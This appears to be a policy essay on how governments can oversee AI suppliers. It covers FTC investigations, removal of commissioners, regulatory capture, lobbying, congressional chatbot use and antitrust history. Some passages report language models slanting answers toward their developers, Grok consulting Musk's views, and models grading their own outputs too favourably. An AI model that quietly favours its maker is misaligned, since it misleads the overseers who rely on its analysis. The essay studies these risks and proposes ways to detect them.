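Competition authorities have more power over companies than auditors do. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American competition and consumer law. Section 6(b) of its founding act lets it order companies to answer questions even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. The FTC had a budget of about $426 million in fiscal 2025 and roughly 1,200 staff.

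In January 2024 the FTC used this power to study three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. It gave the five companies 45 days to hand over their agreements and explain the strategy behind them. It also asked about the cloud companies' influence on decisions such as product releases, the companies' analyses of the competition, and how they competed for computing and other resources.

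FTC staff reported on 17 January 2025 that the cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion. In return, they had received shares in the developers or rights to part of their revenue. In some cases they also had rights to be consulted, to exercise some control or to be an exclusive supplier. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud. If a cloud company invests $4 billion and requires the developer to spend $3 billion of it on the company's computing services, most of the money returns to the company as sales, and the developer builds its systems on that company's machines.

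The FTC staff were concerned that other developers might find it harder to get computing power and engineers, that developers in the partnerships might find it harder to switch cloud providers, and that cloud companies could see confidential information about developers that compete with their own AI teams. The study did not measure whether any of this had happened. The FTC also can't publish trade secrets, so the study described many of the contract terms only in general.

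The report didn't accuse any company of breaking the law, and it ordered no changes. Later that year the companies changed one of the partnerships themselves. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, which left OpenAI freer to use other clouds, but OpenAI also committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

The study shows that compulsory powers can uncover facts about AI suppliers that neither the companies' customers nor investors could see. But it took a year, and the FTC's leadership changed almost as soon as it was finished. All five commissioners voted to release the report, and by the end of March 2025 three had left. The chair, Lina Khan, resigned, as is customary under a new president, and Trump dismissed the other two Democrats, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

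### Who can dismiss a commissioner

One of the two, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. The law allowed a president to remove FTC commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Trump had cited none of these. The Supreme Court had upheld that protection in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935, but it overruled the precedent by six votes to three on 29 June 2026.

The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president. Officials who use some of that power act for the president, who can answer for them only if able to dismiss them. The majority said the FTC uses executive power when it makes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies. One argument for this view is democratic, since voters can remove a president whose officials protect monopolies but can't remove a commissioner. The three dissenting justices replied that Congress had been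 creating independent commissions since 1887 and that the Constitution doesn't mention a general power of removal.

Members of dozens of similar agencies can now probably be dismissed in the same way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Federal Reserve is an exception so far. On the same day, the Court voted 5–4 to let Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook stay in office while a lawsuit over her dismissal continues, according to Ballotpedia. The justices left open whether a president can directly dismiss officials whom agency heads appoint.

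In an older case, *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court ruled that an officer whom only Congress can remove may not execute the laws. Together, the two rulings mean that an American oversight body can hardly have both power over companies and protection from the president. GAO has the protection but mostly writes reports. The FTC can compel and punish companies, but a supplier that wants it to drop a case may now need to persuade only the president.

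Congress could make it harder for a president to control a commission unilaterally, even without restricting dismissals. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of commissioners, or more than a bare majority, for a decision. At most three of the FTC's five members may belong to one party, so if it needed four members present to act, a president who dismissed everyone from the other party would leave it unable to act. That would discourage a president who wanted to use the FTC against a company, but not one who wanted it to leave a company alone, since the FTC would be unable to sue to stop a supplier's merger.

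### AI institutes and the gap between remits

Many government specialists in advanced AI models work in newer bodies with weaker legal foundations. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), began as the AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department, with around $10 million a year and a few dozen staff. It tests models by agreement with their developers. No statute protected its mission, so in June 2025 the commerce secretary was able to rename it and give it new priorities, including helping American companies compete.

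The UK AI Security Institute is larger, with about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. It is part of the science ministry and also relies on companies for access. Both institutes mainly study what models can do, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack. A company could decline to answer either institute's questions about its market position.

The EU AI Office has firmer legal powers. It is part of the European Commission and had more than 125 staff in 2025. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, test the models, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026 under the Act's original timetable. The office is not independent of the Commission, which also wants to attract AI investment to Europe.

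The AI Act also treats a model's reach as a possible source of risk. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This threshold comes closer to measuring dependence than a test of capabilities does, but it does not show whether those users could switch to another supplier.

Some competition authorities have expertise in AI as well as in markets. The FTC created an Office of Technology in 2023, and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) employs dozens of data scientists and engineers. In 2024 the CMA traced more than 90 partnerships and investments linking the same few large technology companies to AI developers. Concentration among AI suppliers falls within competition authorities' remit, at least when it harms competition.

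Public dependence can grow without any such harm. Suppose several good suppliers compete for a benefits agency's contract, the agency picks the best, and eight years later it can't switch to another. A competition authority may find that the contest was fair, an AI institute that the model is safe, and the agency's inspector general that officials followed the purchasing rules. All three would be right, but none would have had to check how many other agencies were in the same position. Congress could direct GAO to find out, which would be much quicker than creating a new body.

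### Civil servants as an early warning

Goodwin and Salem argue that Congress also needs warnings from career civil servants, who keep their jobs when governments change. AI develops too fast for legislators to anticipate every problem, but officials who work with it can see how its use is changing and tell Congress while a rule could still help. They will be less able to do so if AI replaces them, or if their superiors settle the important questions without them.

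Goodwin and Salem think that second change is already under way, because contracts are replacing regulations. When an agency writes a regulation, the law generally requires it to publish a draft and consider public comments, and career staff do most of the work. A contract with an AI company can settle equally important questions, such as what the system may decide without a person, but political appointees can dominate the negotiations and the public may see nothing. Goodwin and Salem want Congress to set limits in law, which agencies would then turn into public purchasing rules. In the longer term, they want career staff to build some of the government's AI.

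Their main example is from Trump's first term, when a career official's disclosure drew attention to the withholding of military aid to Ukraine and led to impeachment proceedings. The official's complaint went through an inspector general, whom Trump dismissed the following year. The warning reached Congress, but it relied on two people whose protection has since weakened. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, told the ABA Journal that the language of the *Slaughter* ruling is broad enough to raise doubts about ordinary civil servants' protection from dismissal, although other precedents still support it.

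The Ukraine case is also easier than dependence on AI suppliers, because it involved a definite decision that an official could recognise as possibly illegal. An official who sees a contract renewed for the fourth time has nothing illegal to report and can't see what other agencies are doing. Civil servants could still provide valuable warnings if somebody regularly asked them, for example, whether their office could work for a month without its AI supplier. Congress could have GAO ask a sample of offices that question each year and publish the totals, so that no individual would have to become a whistleblower.

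### Military secrets

Legislators may never hear about the secret uses of AI they are responsible for overseeing. Most democracies have a committee with access to classified material, but its access often doesn't cover current operations. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, compared the legal powers of committees in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia. They asked whether each could receive a report within 72 hours of a decision to use an autonomous cyber weapon, meaning software that can attack without a person approving each attack.

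At most one country's oversight bodies, the American intelligence committees, could examine a current operation, and only if it falls under intelligence law. Australia's law gives its committee access to secrets but excludes "particular operations" from its work. Britain's committee can examine an operation only if both it and the prime minister agree that the operation has ended, which gives the prime minister a veto. Germany's committee oversees the intelligence services but not the armed forces' cyber units. Malik and colleagues explain this pattern as a bargain in which governments let legislators see secrets in return for a promise not to interfere in current operations.

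American law requires the defence secretary to tell Congress within 48 hours about a sensitive military operation, such as one to kill or capture a named person. For offensive cyber operations under military command, it requires only a quarterly briefing on all operations in the previous three months. If an AI system started a cyberattack on the first day of a quarter, Congress might not hear about it for more than 90 days, and then as one item among many.

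The comparison relies on the researchers' reading of the laws. To check it, they had three copies of a language model code the same laws separately, and all three also found that only the American committees qualified. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but copies of one model can make the same mistakes, and lawyers in each country might read some provisions differently.

Canada has a rule that other countries could adapt. A minister can stop its committee from reviewing a current operation if the review would be harmful, but must give reasons, and the review can go ahead once the operation ends. Malik and colleagues would also require the government to notify the committee when it authorises the weapon. The committee would then know about the authorisation, even if it had to wait to investigate.

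The military's dependence on suppliers should be easier to oversee than military operations. A committee can ask which company's model the military used in an attack, and whether the armed forces could carry on without it, without knowing the target. Those facts are sensitive because an enemy could use them, but they mostly concern contracts and equipment. Legislators could ask for a secret version of a dependency register without renegotiating the agreement over current operations. If they accepted that every military use of AI was an operational matter, they could miss some of the government's most important dependence on suppliers.

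### When oversight gives officials too much power

Stronger oversight of AI companies could also help government officials abuse their power, as Hadshar told Qureshi. An official who can delay a new model can ask for favours in return for approving it. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk shows that officials are willing to use such leverage.

Even a purely technical inspection could remove a check on the government. Hadshar imagines a well-meaning company that secretly builds a way to switch off its AI if officials use it to seize power. An audit that searched models for hidden loyalties would find and remove this safeguard. This loss is probably worth accepting, because the public couldn't tell whether a company's secret mechanism was a safeguard or a means of control.

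The objection is more serious for some powers than for others. A register of the government's own suppliers gives officials facts they should already have and almost no new control over the companies. The power to demand a company's internal documents gives them more control, and the power to block a model gives them a great deal. Since noticing dependence mainly requires facts, a government can greatly improve its monitoring before it needs to give anyone much power over AI companies.

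Where a body needs the power to give orders, one safeguard is to require several overseers to agree on an order but let each publish a warning alone. Suppose three overseers decide independently, and each has a 20% chance of approving an abusive order against a company. If all three must agree, the order has a 0.8% chance of going through. The same rule would also block many good orders, since three overseers who each had an 80% chance of approving a justified order would all approve it only 51% of the time. But if any of them could publish a warning alone, and each had an 80% chance of doing so when it was justified, the public would hear a warning 99% of the time. So it makes sense to require broad agreement before officials can block a model, and to let an auditor, an inspector general or a legislative committee each publish without the others' consent.

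These figures assume that the three overseers decide independently. If one president can dismiss all of them, they may behave more like a single overseer, and the extra signatures would add little. The safeguards would be stronger if the legislature appointed one overseer, another served a fixed term that overlapped two presidencies, and courts could review any order that a company challenged. Under *Slaughter*, a fixed term would not stop the US president from dismissing most officials who can give orders to companies, so Congress and the courts would have to provide more of the protection.

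Hadshar's proposals include giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems. If only the executive had them, legislators and judges could struggle to check its claims about what an AI company had done, or about why an order was urgent. Shared access would help more branches analyse evidence without giving anyone new authority over the companies.

Letting each overseer publish alone also makes mistakes more likely to reach the public, and a false warning could do a small supplier lasting damage. The EU's financial supervisors let a technology company object in writing before they designate it as critical. An overseer could similarly let a company respond before publication and print the reply with the findings, as long as the company had a deadline and could not stop publication.

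## Overseers' reliance on the suppliers' money, staff and software

An audit office can have a secure budget, a head who is hard to dismiss and the right to publish its findings, and still rely on the companies it examines. Its inspectors may hope to work for one of them. The legislators who receive its reports may owe their seats to the industry's money, and the software that sorts its evidence may run on a model from the company under investigation. All of this can be legal, because laws on independence mostly cover appointments, budgets and dismissals.

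### Regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler shaped the theory of regulatory capture by arguing in 1971 that industries generally obtain regulation that works mainly for their benefit. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) had already explained why a few companies with a lot at stake are more likely to act than a large public whose members each lose little. If a rule costs 100 million households $5 a year each and brings four companies $100 million each, the public loses $500 million and the companies gain $400 million. Each company has good reason to spend millions defending the rule, but few households would give up an afternoon to save $5.

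Captured regulation can be strict. The largest AI developers could easily afford a licence that costs $20 million, but the same licence could keep a small rival out of the market.

Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that fast-moving technologies make capture more likely. Regulators need detailed information that keeps changing, and most of it is inside the companies. Dickinson cites the legal scholar Gary Marchant, who says agencies turn to the industry's experts for guidance partly because they lack expertise and resources. For example, an agency whose testing rule is three years old may phone a developer to find out how the newest models work. Each call is sensible, but after enough of them the agency's understanding of the technology comes largely from the company.

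Dickinson concludes that legislators should mostly leave AI to general law, such as contract and tort. Suppliers would then have fewer special rules to shape. But general law does little about dependence, because courts act only when somebody sues, and an agency that willingly renewed its contract has no claim to bring. Much of Dickinson's objection would not apply to a dependency register, because a register would not restrict any technology.

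People allege regulatory capture much more often than they show it. An official may agree with a company because the company is right, or because voters elected a government that shares the company's views. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), set a stricter test. They say an investigator should state what policy would serve the public, in terms that evidence could overturn, then show that actual policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about. They call capture strong if the public would be better off without the regulation, and weak if the regulation still helps but does less good than it should.

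Most claims about AI fall short of this. The Brennan Center (2025) observes that much of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan echoes industry lobbyists' talking points. The similarity is worth investigating, but an administration that already disliked regulation might have written a similar plan without any lobbying. Drafts showing that officials dropped a safeguard after a company objected would be better evidence. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts. Fifteen described companies setting the policy agenda, and 10 described influence over academic research. The interviews are a good guide to what informed people suspect, but they can't establish how often such influence occurs.

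It is easier to show that an overseer relies on suppliers than that suppliers have captured the overseer, because proving reliance doesn't require proving intent. If an inspector can't do the job without one company's software, the inspector's office relies on that company, whatever either of them intends.

### Campaign money

Campaign money seems to buy access more reliably than it buys votes. Kalla and Broockman (2016) worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. The group told some offices, chosen at random, that the people attending were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents. Members of Congress and their senior staff made themselves available three to four times as often when their office had been told to expect donors. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) reviewed dozens of studies of contributions and legislators' votes,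 and found that in about three-quarters of cases, contributions either had no statistically significant effect or appeared to have the opposite effect to the one expected.

AI companies and their investors became major political spenders before the American midterm elections of November 2026. They spent mostly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI-focused super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) uses another tracker's total of $72.3 million, of which committees that favour light regulation spent $27.9 million and those that favour stronger rules spent $44.4 million.

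| Committees | Main funders | Aim | General election results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future network | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Light regulation, with one federal law that overrides state laws | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
| Public First network | Anthropic, which gave $40 million to a linked nonprofit | Binding rules for advanced AI | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
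| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI industry employees, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Less industry control over AI | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

The two largest networks' most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Fortune (2026) reported that committees that favour regulation, including Public First, spent $19 million supporting him. The industry's money therefore funded both sides. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but Lasher then promised to pursue the same AI agenda.

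Leading the Future spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive general election race. Its committees spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican candidate, Darline Graham, who lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". In a North Carolina House race, White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that Leading the Future spent $509,000 supporting the Republican in the primary and the Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 opposing the same candidate in the general election, which the Democrat won.

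The results may reflect a swing to the Democrats more than support for regulation. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and most of the candidates whom the Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed were Republicans. Public First's record also suggests that party mattered more than money, since the Democrats its network backed did well and the Republicans it backed did badly. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but larger shares said the same of other issues, such as the cost of living.

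Campaign spending can influence sitting legislators even when it doesn't change who wins. The clearest example in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) is the cryptocurrency industry's main network, Fairshake, which won all 74 races in which its candidate was the likely or clear favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Money for a near-certain winner can reward loyalty and make the donor look powerful. The committee Leading the Future likewise put most of its general election spending into safe seats. Every member of Congress can also see an $8 million campaign against one candidate, and the committee doesn't need to spend more unless somebody defies it. Its losses in November have probably weakened that threat. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

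Because the networks are rivals, a legislator who offends one may get help from the other, but only on questions that divide the industry, such as safety rules and state laws. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell to governments, so neither has an obvious reason to fund candidates who want agencies to rely less on AI suppliers in general. Each might, however, support a rule that made it easier for agencies to switch away from the other.

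### Lobbying and expert advice

Lobbyists spend much of their time on legislators who already agree with them. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, explain this by treating lobbying as free labour. Legislators don't have enough staff time to pursue all their goals, so lobbyists supply research, drafts and political intelligence for the goals they share, much as the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) supplied state legislators with model bills. Lobbying can therefore shape policy without changing legislators' minds. Suppliers will give plenty of help to a member who wants agencies to adopt AI faster, but a colleague who wants to know how agencies could stop using those suppliers will have to find the staff time elsewhere.

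This help is growing quickly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it this year. Bloomberg Government calculated that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most. That total may include some work on other subjects, since American disclosure forms don't divide a client's fee by topic. Even so, it is more than twenty times the $6 million a year that Congress has declined to spend on reviving its own technology office.

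The companies want different things from Congress, and POGO notes that some favour more oversight. Members have at least 99 AI bills to consider in the current Congress and need someone to explain the technology. A company's engineers may well be the best-informed people available, but their advice can be honest and still one-sided. For example, they can explain why a safety test is impractical, but they have less reason to mention that a government could run the same service on a cheaper model.

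Suppliers also help train legislators' staff. According to Gizmodo's *What Is Congress's Favorite AI Tool?*, OpenAI worked with the nonpartisan Congressional Management Foundation on AI training sessions for senior House and Senate staff. Staff who understand chatbots should be better at overseeing the companies that make them. But a committee would also want training from someone who doesn't sell AI products, particularly on how to compare them and when not to use one.

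### Careers

An official who hopes to work for a company may treat it gently, or may instead pursue it aggressively, because companies like to hire people who have proved their skill, perhaps by winning a case against them. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets. Their evidence mostly suggested that the prospect of a private job made the lawyers more aggressive, although some tests suggested the opposite.

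The difference may come from how visible the work is. Lawyers win cases in public, so being tough can show how able they are. Patent examiners make many small judgements that few outsiders check. People who test AI models or review suppliers' contracts are probably more like patent examiners, unless their office publishes enough for outsiders to judge their work.

Former officials can also sell their connections. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, found that lobbyists who had once worked for an American senator brought in 24% less revenue after that senator left office. The lobbyists knew as much about policy as before, so clients had evidently been paying partly for access to the senator.

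People already move between AI suppliers and government in both directions. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who set up the British institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic the same year. Britain's appointments watchdog told Sunak not to lobby the government for two years after he left office in July 2024, so the restriction ended less than a year after the appointments. In the other direction, Sriram Krishnan left the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz to advise the White House on AI, and senior staff at the British institute came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The US Army commissioned executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir as part-time officers while they kept their company jobs.

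None of these moves is evidence that anyone favoured a company. Governments need people who have built large models, and nearly all of them have worked only at the suppliers. A long ban on returning to industry would make them harder to recruit. For an expert who earns $200,000 in government and could earn $700,000 at a developer, a two-year ban would cost $1 million. Narrower rules would cost recruits less. An institute could require staff to disclose job talks at once, keep them off any work that concerns a former or prospective employer, and publish where they go when they leave.

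### What the House spends on chatbots

Legislators now buy software from the companies they oversee. CNBC searched the House of Representatives' spending records for the 12 months to 31 March 2026 and found $113,740 in payments to AI vendors named in the records. Gizmodo reports that $100,580 went to ChatGPT and $13,160 to Anthropic's Claude. These two products make up the whole total, so the headline figure of nine in ten AI dollars refers to ChatGPT's 88% share of spending on the two.

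ChatGPT's share of spending is lower when the count includes more tools. POPVOX, a civic technology company, searched 15 months of the same records and included other products, such as the transcription service Otter.ai. It found $156,693 in spending, about 72% of it on ChatGPT. Spending in the first quarter of 2026 was three and a half times as high as a year earlier.

Both counts omit what may be the House's most widely used AI product. The House bought about 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot, and staff use roughly half of them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). The spending records don't name Copilot. They list nearly $2.2 million of Microsoft purchases, but the descriptions are too general to show how much of that paid for AI. At $20 a month, the ChatGPT payments would cover only about 420 people for a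 year, so Copilot probably has several times as many users as paid ChatGPT. The counts also omit free accounts, and the Senate's reports don't identify software vendors in the same way. Even a complete list of purchases wouldn't show which developer the House relies on most, because Copilot can use models from more than one.

These purchases also show that a market can be concentrated without making its buyers dependent on one supplier. On CNBC's figures the HHI is nearly 8,000, far above the 1,800 that marks a highly concentrated market. But an aide who uses ChatGPT to summarise bills could switch to Claude the same afternoon. Subscribing doesn't seem to make offices very loyal to the supplier either. Senator Elizabeth Warren uses ChatGPT to look up demographic information and has proposed stricter laws on technology companies. Democratic offices call for tougher oversight of AI more often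 than Republican offices, yet they spent over three times as much.

Dependence starts when an office builds its work around an AI tool. One Republican aide loaded years of contacts and text messages into a personal Claude account, and Claude now maintains a database of every reporter the aide has dealt with and runs the office's communications budget. The aide says, "I don't really have to touch the data in Excel much anymore". Such a setup could cost the House almost nothing and still be harder to replace than a hundred ordinary subscriptions. House officials could find these cases by asking each office which records exist only inside an AI product and which tasks nobody on the staff still does by hand.

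The House bars staff from letting chatbots finalise legislation or giving them constituents' personal information, but most staff told reporters they didn't know the rules, and nobody could name a case of the rules being enforced. One former senior staffer described their office's practice as a "free-for-all".

### AI as an aid to oversight

One argument for AI-assisted oversight is that overseers have more documents than they can read. In April 2026 American agencies' inventories listed 3,611 uses of AI. If each came with 50 pages of contracts and assessments, a staffer reading 40 pages an hour would need more than two years to get through them. If 5% of those pages mentioned exit terms or exclusive rights, an AI tool could find them in a day, and the staffer could read them in under six weeks.

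Caputo describes how the environmental agency spent three years, processed 700,000 comments and published a 200-page explanation to change one number in a recent air pollution standard. Few legislators could examine a record that long without such a tool.

Agencies are adopting AI quickly, and people familiar with the House's operations told reporters that it had moved fast partly to keep up with the executive branch. If an agency can produce a thousand pages of justification in an hour and a committee can't check them, the committee becomes less able to oversee the agency, even if nobody wants to mislead it.

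Legislators with the fewest staff may gain the most from AI. Amber Hulse, a Republican in South Dakota's state senate, where members have no full-time staff, uses it for policy research, speeches and drafting bills. Legislators in that position have often borrowed text from business groups. In Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders say they may prefer a legislator who drafts bills with a trustworthy AI tool to one who relies on lobbyists working for a corporate patron. But their preference depends on the legislator having exclusive control of the tool. Legislators don't have that control over most commercial chatbots, because the maker can change the model or its instructions at any time.

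### Slanted advice

One congressional subcommittee has already used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the questions. If a committee did the same for a hearing on AI suppliers, a slight preference for the tool's maker could do real damage. The model might leave out a knowledgeable critic or suggest questions that the company could easily answer, and the members would see nothing wrong with a list of reasonable names.

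*DarkBench* (Kran and colleagues, 2025) found that some language models favour their developers' products, at least on simple questions. The study put 660 prompts to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral to test for this and five other kinds of manipulative behaviour. Other language models graded the answers and may have made mistakes. The prompts also resembled a consumer's questions more than an auditor's, so the study doesn't settle whether a model would slant its reading of a contract in its developer's favour.

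A model's slant can also reflect its maker's opinions. In July 2025, users of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering controversial questions. xAI acknowledged the problem and changed the model's instructions. Users could easily spot the behaviour because Grok displayed its searches. If training had produced the same preference, it might have left no visible trace.

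A writing tool can shift its users' opinions. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people whether social media is good for society. Some wrote their answers with an AI assistant set up to favour one side. Both their texts and their opinions in a later survey moved towards that side. A legislator's aide knows more about policy than a typical participant, but may also be more rushed.

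An ordinary accuracy test could miss an AI tool's bias towards one supplier. An audit office might use a tool to check 100 contracts with unfair exit terms, 30 of them with the company that made the tool. An unbiased tool that misses 10% of the problems, whoever the supplier is, would find 90 and miss three of the maker's. A biased tool that finds 97% of the problems in other companies' contracts but only 60% in its maker's would find about 86. Its overall score is nearly as good, but it misses 12 of the maker's 30 bad contracts. The office could detect the bias by scoring each supplier's contracts separately. It could also give the tool pairs of contracts that are identical except for the supplier's name, and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

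### One supplier on both sides

An agency may write a report with the same model that a committee later uses to check it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models such as GPT-4 tended to score their own summaries above other texts that human readers considered equally good. A committee that used the same model to grade the agency's report could therefore get too favourable a verdict, even if the model's supplier had no stake in the subject.

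Sharing a supplier also raises a confidentiality problem. A company that runs a committee's chatbot may hold the questions the committee is preparing to ask the company's executives. Contracts and encryption can restrict who sees them, and a supplier that breached those protections would risk losing all its government business. But an overseer investigating its own supplier has to trust those protections when the supplier has the most to gain from breaching them.

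### Withdrawn access

A supplier can also withdraw a tool or limit what it does. The House's version of Copilot will not generate criticism of parties or politicians. That limit is reasonable in an official tool, and staff can still write such criticism themselves, but a similar limit on questions about a company or a legal dispute would directly affect oversight. Governments can cause a withdrawal too. In 2025 the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, lost access to a Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft says it never suspended its services to the court as a whole. A legislature could face a similar problem if the executive pressured or blacklisted the supplier whose model the legislature uses to examine the executive.

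### Choosing an overseer's tools

Using several suppliers is the cheapest protection. A second $20-a-month subscription for ten people in each of the 535 congressional offices would cost about $1.3 million a year, roughly 1% of what companies paid lobbyists for AI-related work in 2025. Staff could use the second model to check anything about the first model's maker, and could keep working if one company withdrew its service. Offices would need to check that the second product does not run on the first company's model.

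Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. So checking one supplier's model against another's is more useful for catching one company's bias than a misunderstanding shared across the industry. This check would also be unreliable if suppliers had a common interest, for example in playing down the cost of leaving any of them.

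An audit office could instead run an open-weight model on its own computers. The maker could not see the office's questions, change the model or switch it off, and auditors could repeat a test on exactly the same version years later. The office would need engineers and suitable machines, and would have to accept a somewhat less capable model. Running the model in-house would not remove any slant that its developer had trained into it. French finance ministry officials, for example, adapted Meta's Llama to handle parliamentary amendments for the government, so the model's behaviour still partly reflects Meta's choices. A ministry also controls it, which would be a drawback if parliament wanted to use it to scrutinise ministers.

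Legislators could also make Hadshar's proposal of shared access to the best AI a legal guarantee. A law could require any company that sells a model to the executive to offer the legislature, the courts and audit bodies the same version at the same time and on the same terms, and to give them a year's notice before withdrawing it. Overseers should hold their own contracts, because a ministry that bought the service for them could also cancel it. Equal access would not make the model's advice impartial. If one supplier pulled far ahead of the rest, as in Cotra's scenario, overseers would have the same system as the executive, but nobody could check it without its maker's help.

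These remedies work better together because each covers a weakness of the others. An audit office might use the best commercial models for routine work, a second supplier's model for anything about the first supplier, and its own open-weight model for its most sensitive questions. It could record each tool's purpose, test results and version in something like the "Model and System Dossier" that Caputo proposes for agencies' AI. If an inquiry later went wrong, investigators could find out which model the office had used and how well it had performed in tests.

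Some staff should also keep doing the work without AI, for example by rereading a random sample of the contracts the tool has cleared. This would take a small team a few weeks a year, and the office would still have people who knew how to review a contract if it lost the tool.

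## How a warning becomes law or enforcement

An audit office with its own tools can publish a warning that no supplier has shaped, but a supplier doesn't have to change anything until someone with legal power makes a binding decision. Suppose American auditors report that 40 essential services run on one company's models and that none could switch to another supplier within a year. For Congress to respond with a new law, a committee chair must first put the report on the agenda ahead of hundreds of others. Passing a remedy then usually takes a majority of the House, 60 of 100 senators and the president's signature. An agency needs clear legal authority to apply the law, and the courts must uphold it if the company sues. The agency must then enforce it for years with a budget that a later Congress could cut.

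The warning can stall at any of these steps. If an existing law covers what the company is doing, officials can skip the first two and go to court. Antitrust law, which bans some ways of gaining or keeping a monopoly, has given American officials that option since 1890.

### Three dominant companies

Standard Oil refined about 90% of America's oil by around 1880. In 1879 a committee of New York's legislature exposed the secret discounts that railways gave the company. Eleven years later, Congress passed the Sherman Act, the first federal antitrust law, with only one vote against it. Ohio sued Standard Oil in 1890 and won in 1892, but the company eventually regrouped under a parent firm in New Jersey, where the law was more permissive. In 1895 the Supreme Court weakened the Sherman Act by ruling that it didn't apply to a monopoly in manufacturing. Federal officials didn't sue Standard Oil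 until 1906, after the journalist Ida Tarbell had published a damning history of the company. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Standard Oil into 34 companies.

By then, new oil fields had brought in rivals, and Standard Oil's share of refining had already fallen to roughly 64%. The 34 companies had the same shareholders and mostly sold in different regions, so at first they hardly competed. Their share prices rose sharply, and John D. Rockefeller, the founder, became richer.

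AT&T ran most of the American telephone network and bought nearly all its equipment from its own subsidiary, Western Electric. The federal communications regulator criticised this arrangement in 1939, and the Justice Department sued in 1949 to separate the two companies. The Defense Department, which relied on AT&T for missile systems and for running a nuclear weapons laboratory, urged the Justice Department to hold back. Under a 1956 settlement, AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its patents and stay out of unregulated businesses. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger et al., 2020) found that free access to the patents led to more innovation in other industries, but not in telephone equipment, where AT&T was still its own main customer.

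The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974. In 1981 the defence secretary asked it to drop this case too, but in January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies, which it did in 1984. Its share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% that year to roughly half by the mid-1990s. Local service remained with seven regional monopolies, one of which bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name.

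The Federal Trade Commission began investigating Google in 2011. Its staff recommended suing over some of the company's practices, but the commissioners closed the case in January 2013. In October 2020 the Justice Department sued Google for paying phone makers and browser companies to make it the default search engine. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. In September 2025, when Google still handled about nine in ten searches, he banned exclusive deals and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

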